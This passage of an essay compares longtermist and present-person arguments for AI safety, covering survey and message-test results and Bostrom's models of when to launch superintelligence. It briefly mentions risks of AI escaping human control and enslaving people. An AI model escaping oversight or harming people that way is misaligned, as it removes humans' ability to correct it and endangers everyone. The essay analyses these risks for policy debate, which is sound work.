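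These are all dividing options, so MacAskill's reply is more useful than a general complaint that the agreement is too neat. He had reason to favour the word "longtermism", having just written a book about it, but he recommended promoting both ideas to see which caught on. One reader defended Alexander by pointing out that nobody works on AI risk without first accepting the arguments that it is real. Teaching people longtermism first doesn't remove that step, and it adds another that many will reject.

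### A change of label

Claire Zabel led a team at Open Philanthropy that worked to expand the community of longtermist effective altruists. In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) argued in a personal capacity that recruiters should emphasize existential risk more, and effective altruism and longtermism less. In Zabel's view, neither philosophy was a "crux" for work on existential risk, meaning that someone could reject both and still have good reason to do it.

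She asked readers to imagine that everyone working on existential risk woke up without their memories and then heard the arguments about AI. They would want to recruit others, but they probably wouldn't start by teaching recruits moral philosophy. She also thought there was something slightly dishonest about the existing approach of introducing people to a broad philosophy of doing good in the hope that they would work on one particular problem.

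Zabel mentioned evidence against her proposal. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come to it through effective altruism, and in 2022 she knew of relatively few who were drawn to it by existential risk alone. She also wrote that the goals could diverge if, for example, longtermists one day decided that the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that have experiences) mattered more than preventing AI from acting against human interests, and the two aims conflicted. An advocate who had never compared the options would be less likely to mention these points.

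According to *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification* (2023), many people had already started working on AI risk and pandemics without being strongly motivated by the long-term future, although others still called these causes longtermist.

Open Philanthropy renamed Zabel's team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". A global catastrophic risk threatens a large part of humanity, whether or not anyone survives. Barnes listed similar changes elsewhere in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023). Giving What We Can called a new fund "Risk and Resilience", and the Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund.

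Barnes expected the new label to attract money and workers, which longtermists should welcome, but he worried that if everyone talked only about catastrophes, other work to improve the long-term future, such as reforming institutions, might lose support. If preventing a catastrophe leaves humanity with a future worth only 1% of what it could have been, raising that to 100% would be worth 99 times as much to a longtermist as preventing the catastrophe was.

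His other objection was about honest reasoning. Barnes guessed that reducing catastrophic risks was probably not the most cost-effective way to help the people and animals alive today. If he was right and longtermism later turned out to be false, donors should move their money elsewhere. But people who had never heard that their work depended on longtermism would see no reason to switch. He also thought it was generally wrong to persuade someone with one reason while acting on another, unless the speaker was open about it.

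Barnes suspected that the changes were almost entirely about public relations. Several people who knew about them disagreed. Zabel replied that she had drafted her argument in summer 2022 and that forecasts that AI would arrive sooner had since strengthened it. A researcher at Giving What We Can explained that its new category was for donors with different moral views, some of whom wanted to protect future generations and others to help people alive today. An AI safety researcher wrote that the change wasn't aimed only at the public, because some people doing the work, including the researcher, weren't longtermists.

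Barnes then asked that researcher whether someone who gave longtermism almost no credence would do more good by donating to AI safety than to global health or animal welfare. The researcher said yes, but gave no figures. Someone from the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on improving important institutions, said its rough calculations also favoured preventing catastrophes, even over the next ten years. Those calculations left out animals and had very wide margins of error.

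### What message tests found

Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, a funding proposal, said that the debate rested largely on speculation about how the public would react. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records a grant of $88,240 for experiments on the question.

MacAskill cited earlier tests by Rethink Priorities in which the three most successful messages concerned preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, the danger to people's children and grandchildren, and a good future for "the children of their children". He concluded that longtermism and existential risk were about equally popular. A reader of his reply objected that two of the three messages were mainly about risk. When Rethink Priorities asked, in the same project, how much the government should prepare for about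 ten dangers, AI came last.

In *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), Rethink Priorities reported three larger pilot studies:

| Sample | What participants rated | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,400 US adults | Eight causes, each with a moderate or a more controversial description | Participants generally liked the controversial descriptions less |
| About 2,100 US adults | Nine terms, their descriptions, or both | Longtermism did poorly in every version, while global catastrophic risk reduction did fairly well |
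| About 1,200 UK adults | Causes and movements, each with a name and a description | On a seven-point scale, AI safety averaged 6.00 and longtermism 4.75 |

Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people in the British study would rate AI safety above longtermism. Global catastrophic risk reduction scored 5.95, almost the same as AI safety. These results support Alexander's advice to avoid the word "longtermism". But longtermism's average score of 4.75 was still above the middle of the scale, so the typical participant didn't dislike the idea.

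The results are less informative about his preferred replacement, the warning that AI might kill you and everyone you know, because none of the studies tested it. The closest was the first study's controversial description of AI risk, which mentioned human extinction. The moderate description mentioned making AI safe "through research and regulation". If the general pattern in that study holds for AI, the more frightening description is less popular.

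The wording may also explain part of longtermism's low score. Participants read that longtermism was about influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed concrete dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Some may have preferred the concrete description. Each participant also rated several items, which encouraged comparisons that people rarely make when they see a single campaign. Rethink Priorities warned readers not to rely heavily on these pilots until further studies had tested more descriptions.

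The public's preferences were hard to predict. Users of Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, got four of six questions about the results wrong. For example, they wrongly expected British participants to prefer effective giving to AI safety. Confident guesses about which argument the public will accept, whether Alexander's or MacAskill's, therefore deserve some doubt.

### The public case from 2023 to 2026

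Well-known appeals to the public have mostly left longtermism out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes the May 2023 statement, signed by many prominent AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention future generations or any moral view, and it doesn't say that AI should come first. People who disagree about population ethics can sign a statement like this without any suspicious convergence.

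More recent campaigns also focus on people alive now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It listed dangers ranging from people losing their economic role and freedoms to human extinction. In 2026, Axios and The Irish Times ran headlines about AI killing us all.

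These examples fit Alexander's advice, though he may have had little influence on them, since people usually campaign against dangers to themselves anyway. *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (2024) independently made the same argument, and described it as more urgent than before because many people now expected powerful AI sooner. It added that most people barely care about what might happen in twenty years. Many who say that AI wouldn't kill anyone turn out to mean that they don't expect dangerous AI in their lifetime, so an advocate may have to discuss when it will arrive before what it might do.

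Advocates still disagreed about the factual claim in late 2025. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* argued that nobody needs longtermism to consider existential risk a top priority, though they probably do need it to justify work on making a surviving civilisation better in the far future. Thornley replied that concern for future people was a crux. In the more optimistic of his calculations with Shulman, reducing existential risk costs about $9,000 per living person saved, which would be enough to save about two people from malaria. The $16,000 figure given earlier is higher because it counted only the five billion deaths that define a global catastrophe.

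Another reader thought Thornley was clearly wrong. If it took $26 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, to lower the risk by one percentage point, saving a living person would cost $325. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 28, nearly all of it due to different assumptions about how much risk the money would remove. Thornley accepted that there was little evidence to guide anyone's estimate of this, including his own.

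A later clarification of *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* was that most people who reject longtermism still care about future people, but less the further away those people are, so reducing existential risk can still look very good to them. This is more plausible than the original claim, but it is no longer a claim that AI safety comes first on the present-person view. Another reader expected even the broader agreement to last only a few decades, because governments would eventually pay for the cheap measures that everyone supports and leave longtermists with projects that only they value.

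### Do people who reject longtermism put AI first?

If the agreement is robust, people who reject longtermism should give AI about as high a priority as people who accept it. The best evidence comes from surveys of effective altruists. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* reports about 3,000 responses from late 2022. 46% agreed that our impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. Those who agreed tended to give AI risk a higher priority. The link was much weaker for biosecurity and nuclear security.

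This contrast matters because work on all three causes could prevent extinction. People's support for work on pandemics and nuclear war seems to vary little with their view of longtermism, as one would expect if concern for living people were enough to justify that work. Their support for AI safety depends more on their view of longtermism. By this test, agreement on AI safety looks less robust than agreement on pandemics.

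Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found a similar pattern in about 1,850 responses. A commenter suggested that many supporters of AI safety were worried about the next ten years and didn't need longtermism. The survey team replied that people who rated AI higher wanted to give longtermist causes almost twice as large a share of resources, and near-term causes a smaller one. But the survey labelled the first category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who feared that AI would soon kill everyone alive might also have chosen it.

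Many effective altruists prioritise AI without being strong longtermists. About 70% of respondents in 2024 considered AI risk a top or near-top priority, and average agreement with the longtermist statement had fallen slightly since 2022. If no more than 46% agreed with it in 2024, at least 24% rated AI that highly without agreeing. These people may still care a great deal about future generations, since the statement expresses strong longtermism. Neither survey included a question on whether only people alive today count, so the results don't show how people with the present-person view rank AI.

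The link between the two beliefs could also have an innocent explanation. Sanjay (2023) argued in *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?* that they should be independent, because the moral importance of future people doesn't depend on what AI will do in the next few decades. A reader disagreed, arguing that longtermism makes sense only if we can affect the far future, and that a large near-term danger would give us a way to do so. Believing that AI is dangerous could therefore be a reason to accept longtermism. Others suggested that people who take abstract arguments seriously are more likely to be persuaded of both.

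Another person in the thread, whose view was largely present-focused, gave a detailed answer and put the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at between 1% and 5%. If this person could lower the risk by one in a million, they would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive. They still thought they could do as much good in other ways, without the danger that safety research would speed up AI. Saving 8,000 people with bednets would cost about $44 million at GiveWell's current figure, so most of the disagreement must be about whether one person's work can lower the risk by that much. This is only an anecdote from one person who chose to answer, but it shows that someone can take the risk seriously and still put other causes first.

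Older data on how people change their minds don't settle the matter either. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of effective altruists had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to a category that combined the long-term future with catastrophic and existential risks. These percentages don't show how likely supporters of each cause were to switch, and the category mixes the two motives that the test is meant to separate.

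### When a persuasive argument misleads

A doctor might warn one smoker about cancer and remind another how much cigarettes cost. Both reasons are true, and nobody would accuse the doctor of bad faith for choosing the one more likely to persuade each smoker. A longtermist who tells a parent that AI could kill their children, and believes it, is doing much the same thing. Alexander also gave his advice in public and said that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so. Rethink Priorities wrote that advocates shouldn't use its tests to disguise their true beliefs.

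The choice of argument is also poor evidence about whether the moral views agree. An advocate who wants support from people who reject longtermism will talk about living people whether or not AI safety is the best way to help them. In terms of Eleanor's calculation, a and b are nearly equal, so hearing the argument should barely change her confidence that the views agree.

The argument misleads if the listener would act differently after learning what the speaker believes. Suppose a donor holds the present-person view, and the advocate accepts Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, which imply that bednets save more living people per dollar than AI safety does. The advocate can still truthfully say that AI might kill everyone the donor knows. But the donor will probably conclude that AI safety is the best way to protect people alive today, which the advocate believes is false.

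Arguing without longtermism can also mislead donors if their money pays for something the argument doesn't support. A reader of Barnes's post thought the warning about "you and everyone you know" was very misleading coming from people who seriously considered only disasters that kill practically everyone. A donor who wants to protect their family has just as much reason to prevent a pandemic that would kill half of humanity. If a fund attracts this donor by citing the danger to their family and then builds a refuge for a few thousand strangers, it has used their money for a purpose they didn't choose.

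Giving What We Can's new category could mislead donors who aren't longtermists, because the charity's researcher said that it might include recommendations that only make sense to a longtermist. The charity can avoid this by saying which recommendations those are. Whether people need this detail depends on the decision they are making. Voters deciding whether to support safety rules mainly need to know whether the rules are worth their cost, and the danger to living people may be enough to answer that. A donor choosing between AI safety and bednets needs to know how the two compare on the donor's own moral view.

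## When to build superintelligence

Delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, gives researchers time to make it safer, which matters for everyone who might ever live. But people alive today would keep ageing and dying during the delay, and a safe superintelligence might have developed medicine that let some of them live much longer. We should therefore expect the total view, which also counts future people, to favour a longer delay than the present-person view, which counts only people alive today.

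The philosopher Nick Bostrom has examined the trade-off under both views. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) works out what the total view implies and compares it with person-affecting views. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) returns to the question for people alive today. Bostrom's early work on extinction helped to found longtermism, so he had some reason to hope that the views would agree, but he found that they don't.

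### Why a longtermist can wait

*Astronomical Waste* begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. On the total view, this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

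Galaxies last for billions of years, and we are unlikely to speed up or delay their settlement by more than a few decades. If humanity dies out first, it loses all of that time. Bostrom therefore estimates that, for a utilitarian with the total view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years. Such a utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

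Bostrom's answer for person-affecting views depends on how long people alive today could live. If none of them will live long enough to benefit from settling space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He considers that a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is very important but doesn't automatically come first. Lewis's estimate led to a similar conclusion 15 years later.

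If new technology might let some people alive today live for an extremely long time, they would lose far more than 40 years of life if humanity went extinct. Safety then matters more, but so does speed, because they benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. Someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone.

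Lewis noted in passing that survivors might live for centuries, which would strengthen the present-person case for AI safety. But the same assumption makes delaying superintelligence much worse for people alive today, which is a problem for anyone who wants both views to support the same AI policy.

### Launch now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

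(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom included the 97% calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply that launching would lower life expectancy. When a reader in the discussion beneath the paper took 97% to be the risk he thinks humanity should accept, he replied that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. At a 96% risk, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, but only because a 4% chance of living 1,400 years outweighs a 96% chance of dying immediately.

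The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. If ten years of safety research would reduce the risk from 96% to 10%, launching today would be much worse for people alive now than waiting, even though it would be better for them than never launching.

The limit is lower if superintelligence adds fewer years to life expectancy or if people value distant years less. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's models, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33, so his equations imply a limit of 44%. The limit is higher if life after the launch would also be better than life now.

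### How long people alive today should wait

The next model adds safety research, which lowers the risk at launch by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile, people die at a rate that leaves them an average of 40 years to live. The best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer save enough people to make up for those who die waiting. The table gives some undiscounted results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

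| How fast the risk falls | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% a year | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait before building superintelligence is short when safety research is fast, because researchers soon remove most of the risk. It can also be short when research is slow, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in this model is to build it at once.

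That result is fragile. With a 3% discount rate, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best wait returns to zero. Adding a moderate reluctance to gamble with one's life raises it to 4.4 years. Results for faster safety research are more stable. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait stays between 6.7 and 11.3 years under the same changes.

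Bostrom then allows for uneven progress on safety. Until someone can build superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with safety research. He expects rapid gains in the first weeks or months, slower gains for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

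If researchers can also test how dangerous a system is, they shouldn't fix a launch date in advance. In the version of the model with testing, the chance that a system fails a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 95% risk will fail repeatedly, but tests usually won't clearly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Developers should launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. Testing helps only if they are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

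People alive today also have different interests. Those who are old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old can expect to live for several more decades. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, since they tend to have less time left and less to lose. He rejects the idea that a life is complete at about 70, which would give more weight to the interests of the young and favour a longer wait. He thinks people value extra years less in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve.

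None of these models shows that governments should oppose a pause. Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He worries that a real pause might move development to military projects or less careful countries, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. AI might also advance dangerously fast after a pause if computer hardware kept improving during it. He is less worried about a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because competitors would eventually catch up and end the pause.

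### The same choice under both views

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the longtermist analysis for future work, but a simple model can put the two answers side by side. This model is original and much cruder than Bostrom's. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch is 30% today and falls at a continuous rate of k = 0.1, or roughly 10% a year. Waiting also carries a yearly hazard m, the chance of losing the benefits of superintelligence before the launch. The chance of success after waiting t years is

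e^(−mt) × (1 − P), where P = 0.3e^(−kt)

Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as the safety it adds, kP, is greater than what the hazard takes away, m(1 − P). The two are equal when

P = m/(m + k)

The best plan is to wait until the risk falls to this threshold and then launch.

The two views use different values of m. On the present-person view, m is the ordinary chance of dying, 0.025 a year, so the threshold is 20% and the wait is about four years. For a longtermist, the death of one person doesn't end humanity's future, so m is only the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence. If m is 0.001 a year, or about 10% a century, the threshold is about 1% and the wait is 34 years.

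| Launch date | Chance that a person alive today benefits | Chance that humanity has a good future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 70% | 70% |
| In 4 years | 72% | 80% |
| In 10 years | 69% | 88% |
| In 34 years | 42% | 96% |

Delaying the launch of superintelligence from year 4 to year 34 would, in expectation, deprive about 2.4 billion people alive today of its benefits, but it would raise humanity's chance of a good future by 16 percentage points. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whose interests count.

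The views agree much more about safety research. If research made the risk fall twice as fast, and the launch took place on the best date under each view, the chance of success would rise from 72% to 79% on the present-person view and from 96% to 97% on the longtermist one. The views disagree more about delay because, as the earlier algebra implies, delay changes who lives to see the launch as well as reducing the risk.

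The two views disagree more when safety research is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the present-person view favours launching immediately, at a 30% risk, while the longtermist view favours waiting 119 years. An advocate who says both views put AI safety first should therefore say whether that includes delaying the launch, and for how long.

The model omits a lot, including the years that people live before the launch. Counting those years makes little difference. Bostrom's formula, which includes them, gives a threshold of 19.4% and a wait of 4.3 years with the same inputs. The longtermist result is more sensitive to the assumed hazard from other existential risks. If that hazard is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, a longtermist should wait only 12 years.

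The model also assigns no value to a future without superintelligence. A longtermist who thinks humanity could flourish without it might wait much longer, or never launch. Finally, the model assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year and that someone controls the launch date. In reality, several companies and governments are competing, and a delay could increase the risk if it gave the lead to a less careful one.

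### What else people alive today care about

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's models count how long and how well people live but leave out most of their other wishes, such as many people's wish for humanity to continue after they die. He suspects that most ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

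A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, whom other readers identify as Jan Kulveit, similarly argued that people want their children to have happy lives, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences. He replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier one. He thought the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the longtermist analysis that he had set aside.

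The reply about parents is reasonable, but it is harder to justify setting aside the wish for survival. People alive today have that wish, so someone who counts only their interests could still give it weight. The strength of the wish matters. One reader pointed out that political debate is almost entirely about the lives of people alive today, which suggests the wish may be weak. But even a fairly weak wish could change the launch date a lot.

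Another reader showed this by rerunning Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who wouldn't give up any do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that could wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008. Waiting 11 years instead of eight months would reduce the risk from about 19% to 6%.

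Life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so accepting a slightly lower life expectancy allows a much later launch. The table above shows the same pattern. Waiting ten years instead of four lowers the figure for people alive today by about three percentage points and raises the figure for humanity by about eight. A society that cared mostly about living people but also somewhat about later ones might therefore choose a date well after the best one on the present-person view.

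Another objection builds on a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says the risk of doom can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader compared a 97% chance of killing everyone with a policy that is certain to kill 97% of people. If survivors get 1,400 years in both cases, the two have the same effect on average life expectancy. Most people would find the second policy monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because it is certain to leave survivors who could have descendants.

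Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people at random differently from allowing a risky technology to develop, even if the consequences were the same. The second policy would also leave people with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but both go beyond counting life-years. They support his statement that the 97% figure isn't a recommendation.

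Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a reader by saying that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want someone to analyse the odds. That is true, but his analogy concerns one patient who takes a risk for their own benefit. A launch imposes the same risk on billions of people, including young people whose interests favour a longer wait, so consent matters more.

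Other readers questioned whether extinction is the worst that could happen. Superintelligence could leave many people alive but enslaved to the AI or to whoever controls it. This would favour more caution even if only living people counted. If every catastrophe in the simple model above were as bad for people alive today as success would be good, the present-person threshold would fall from 20% to 10%, and the best wait would rise from 4 years to 11.

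People might also live longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine cut the chance of dying to 0.1% a year, the simple model would give the same 34-year wait on both views. The present-person wait might be even longer, since people would have less to gain from the launch. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much later launch, perhaps in 50 years. One reader objected that he models this possibility, which could greatly change the result, without estimating how likely it is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

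### Is it Bostrom's own view?

In the discussion, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the present-person view is correct and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He described it as a possible part of a more complex view, or as one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its plausibility. He wanted to examine one element of ethics at a time.

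Häggström calls the statement that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as merely what one moral view implies, while policymakers may take it as advice. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the longtermist one for a future that may not come.

The criticism is partly fair. Bostrom mentions existing people in his subtitle and says near the beginning that his argument is restricted to them. But some of his most memorable sentences omit this restriction, such as the claim that risky surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. A politician who remembers only the analogy could easily conclude that speed is best on any moral view.

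His work as a whole makes it harder to accuse him of hiding behind a moral view. He had already published the longtermist argument in 2003, including the point that people who reject the total view should care more about speed. An author guided by a preference for safety could easily have avoided this result by counting deaths from extinction but not deaths from delay.

One could instead suspect a preference for speed. Someone who hopes to live for centuries has a motive to conclude that an early launch is best for everyone alive, much like the cryonics enthusiasts Lewis mentions. That motive is a reason to look closely at the inputs that favour speed, such as the assumption that everyone would receive treatments that let them live for 1,400 years, but not to reject the equations, which anyone can check.

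### Who became an accelerationist?

MacAskill predicted in 2022 that some people who joined the field to protect the living would come to favour faster AI. The argument, at least, had appeared by 2026. According to Häggström, Bostrom hinted at it in an October 2025 interview before publishing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One reader of the paper went further, arguing that a pause would probably cause grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress. The reader later said that the case for acceleration depended largely on the risk being low.

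This isn't good evidence that recruits changed sides in the way MacAskill feared. Bostrom was a founder of the field and had seen the argument for speed in 2003. Testing MacAskill's worry would require following people who joined because of the danger to living people and seeing what they supported several years later.

Someone can hold the present-person view and still favor delaying superintelligence. One reader who defended person-affecting views put the risk of AI ruin well above 50% and thought pausing for several years made sense. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, people alive today should wait more than nine years.

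Arguments for acceleration can also involve suspicious convergence. Suppose the head of an AI company says that building superintelligence quickly is best for investors, patients and the long-term future. This claim is much like Oliver's about the opera, and the simple model shows why we should doubt it. Even if speed is best for patients, a longtermist has good reason to want a longer wait.

### Calls to slow AI

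Public calls for delay often appeal to both moral views, so their reasons may not show which view supports the policy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, and that a fair analysis has to include the deaths superintelligence could prevent.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom mainly about facts. They think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, people alive today do best to wait 35.5 years before launching. If safety research makes no progress at that risk, they should never launch. A ban could therefore be right even if only people alive today count, so one can accept the case for it without accepting longtermism.

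The harm from delaying superintelligence gets less attention than the danger of building it. One reader who supported a pause answered many of Bostrom's warnings about how a pause could go wrong, arguing that a successful one would avoid most of those problems and should last until there was global agreement to lift it. But the reader didn't address the people who would die of old age and disease in the meantime. That omission matters little if the risk from superintelligence is near 99%, but a great deal if it is 10%.

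Häggström, by contrast, accepts that a safe superintelligence would probably offer excellent prospects for longer life. He still opposes a rush, because he cares about future generations and thinks developers need the public's consent. He is 58 and mentions his own chances of living to 65, so he has a personal reason to fear an AI catastrophe too. But he has less time to wait than most people alive today, and Bostrom's models suggest that his narrow self-interest would favour an earlier launch than theirs. His opposition is therefore some evidence that people who understand what they could lose by waiting can reject a launch for reasons the models leave out.

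In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Häggström describes as a vision of AI fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* dealt with risks such as misuse, concentrated power and AI that escapes human control, but still insisted on pushing ahead. Those risks threaten both living people and later generations, so concern about them is weak evidence about anyone's moral view.

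If we know how large someone thinks the risk is, we can learn more about their moral view from how long a delay they would accept than from whether they support a short pause. A pause of a year or two after developers have built a dangerous system can make sense whether they care only about people alive today or also about future generations. But if they think the risk is 10% and falling by a tenth each year, a 20-year delay is hard to defend for the sake of people alive today alone, though easy to defend for the sake of future generations.

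Calls to wait until superintelligence is "safe", such as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, have the same ambiguity. In the simple model, a 20% risk is low enough to launch under the present-person view, but under the longtermist view the risk must fall to about 1%. People with the two views could sign the same statement and support the same ban for four years, then disagree for the next thirty about whether to lift it.
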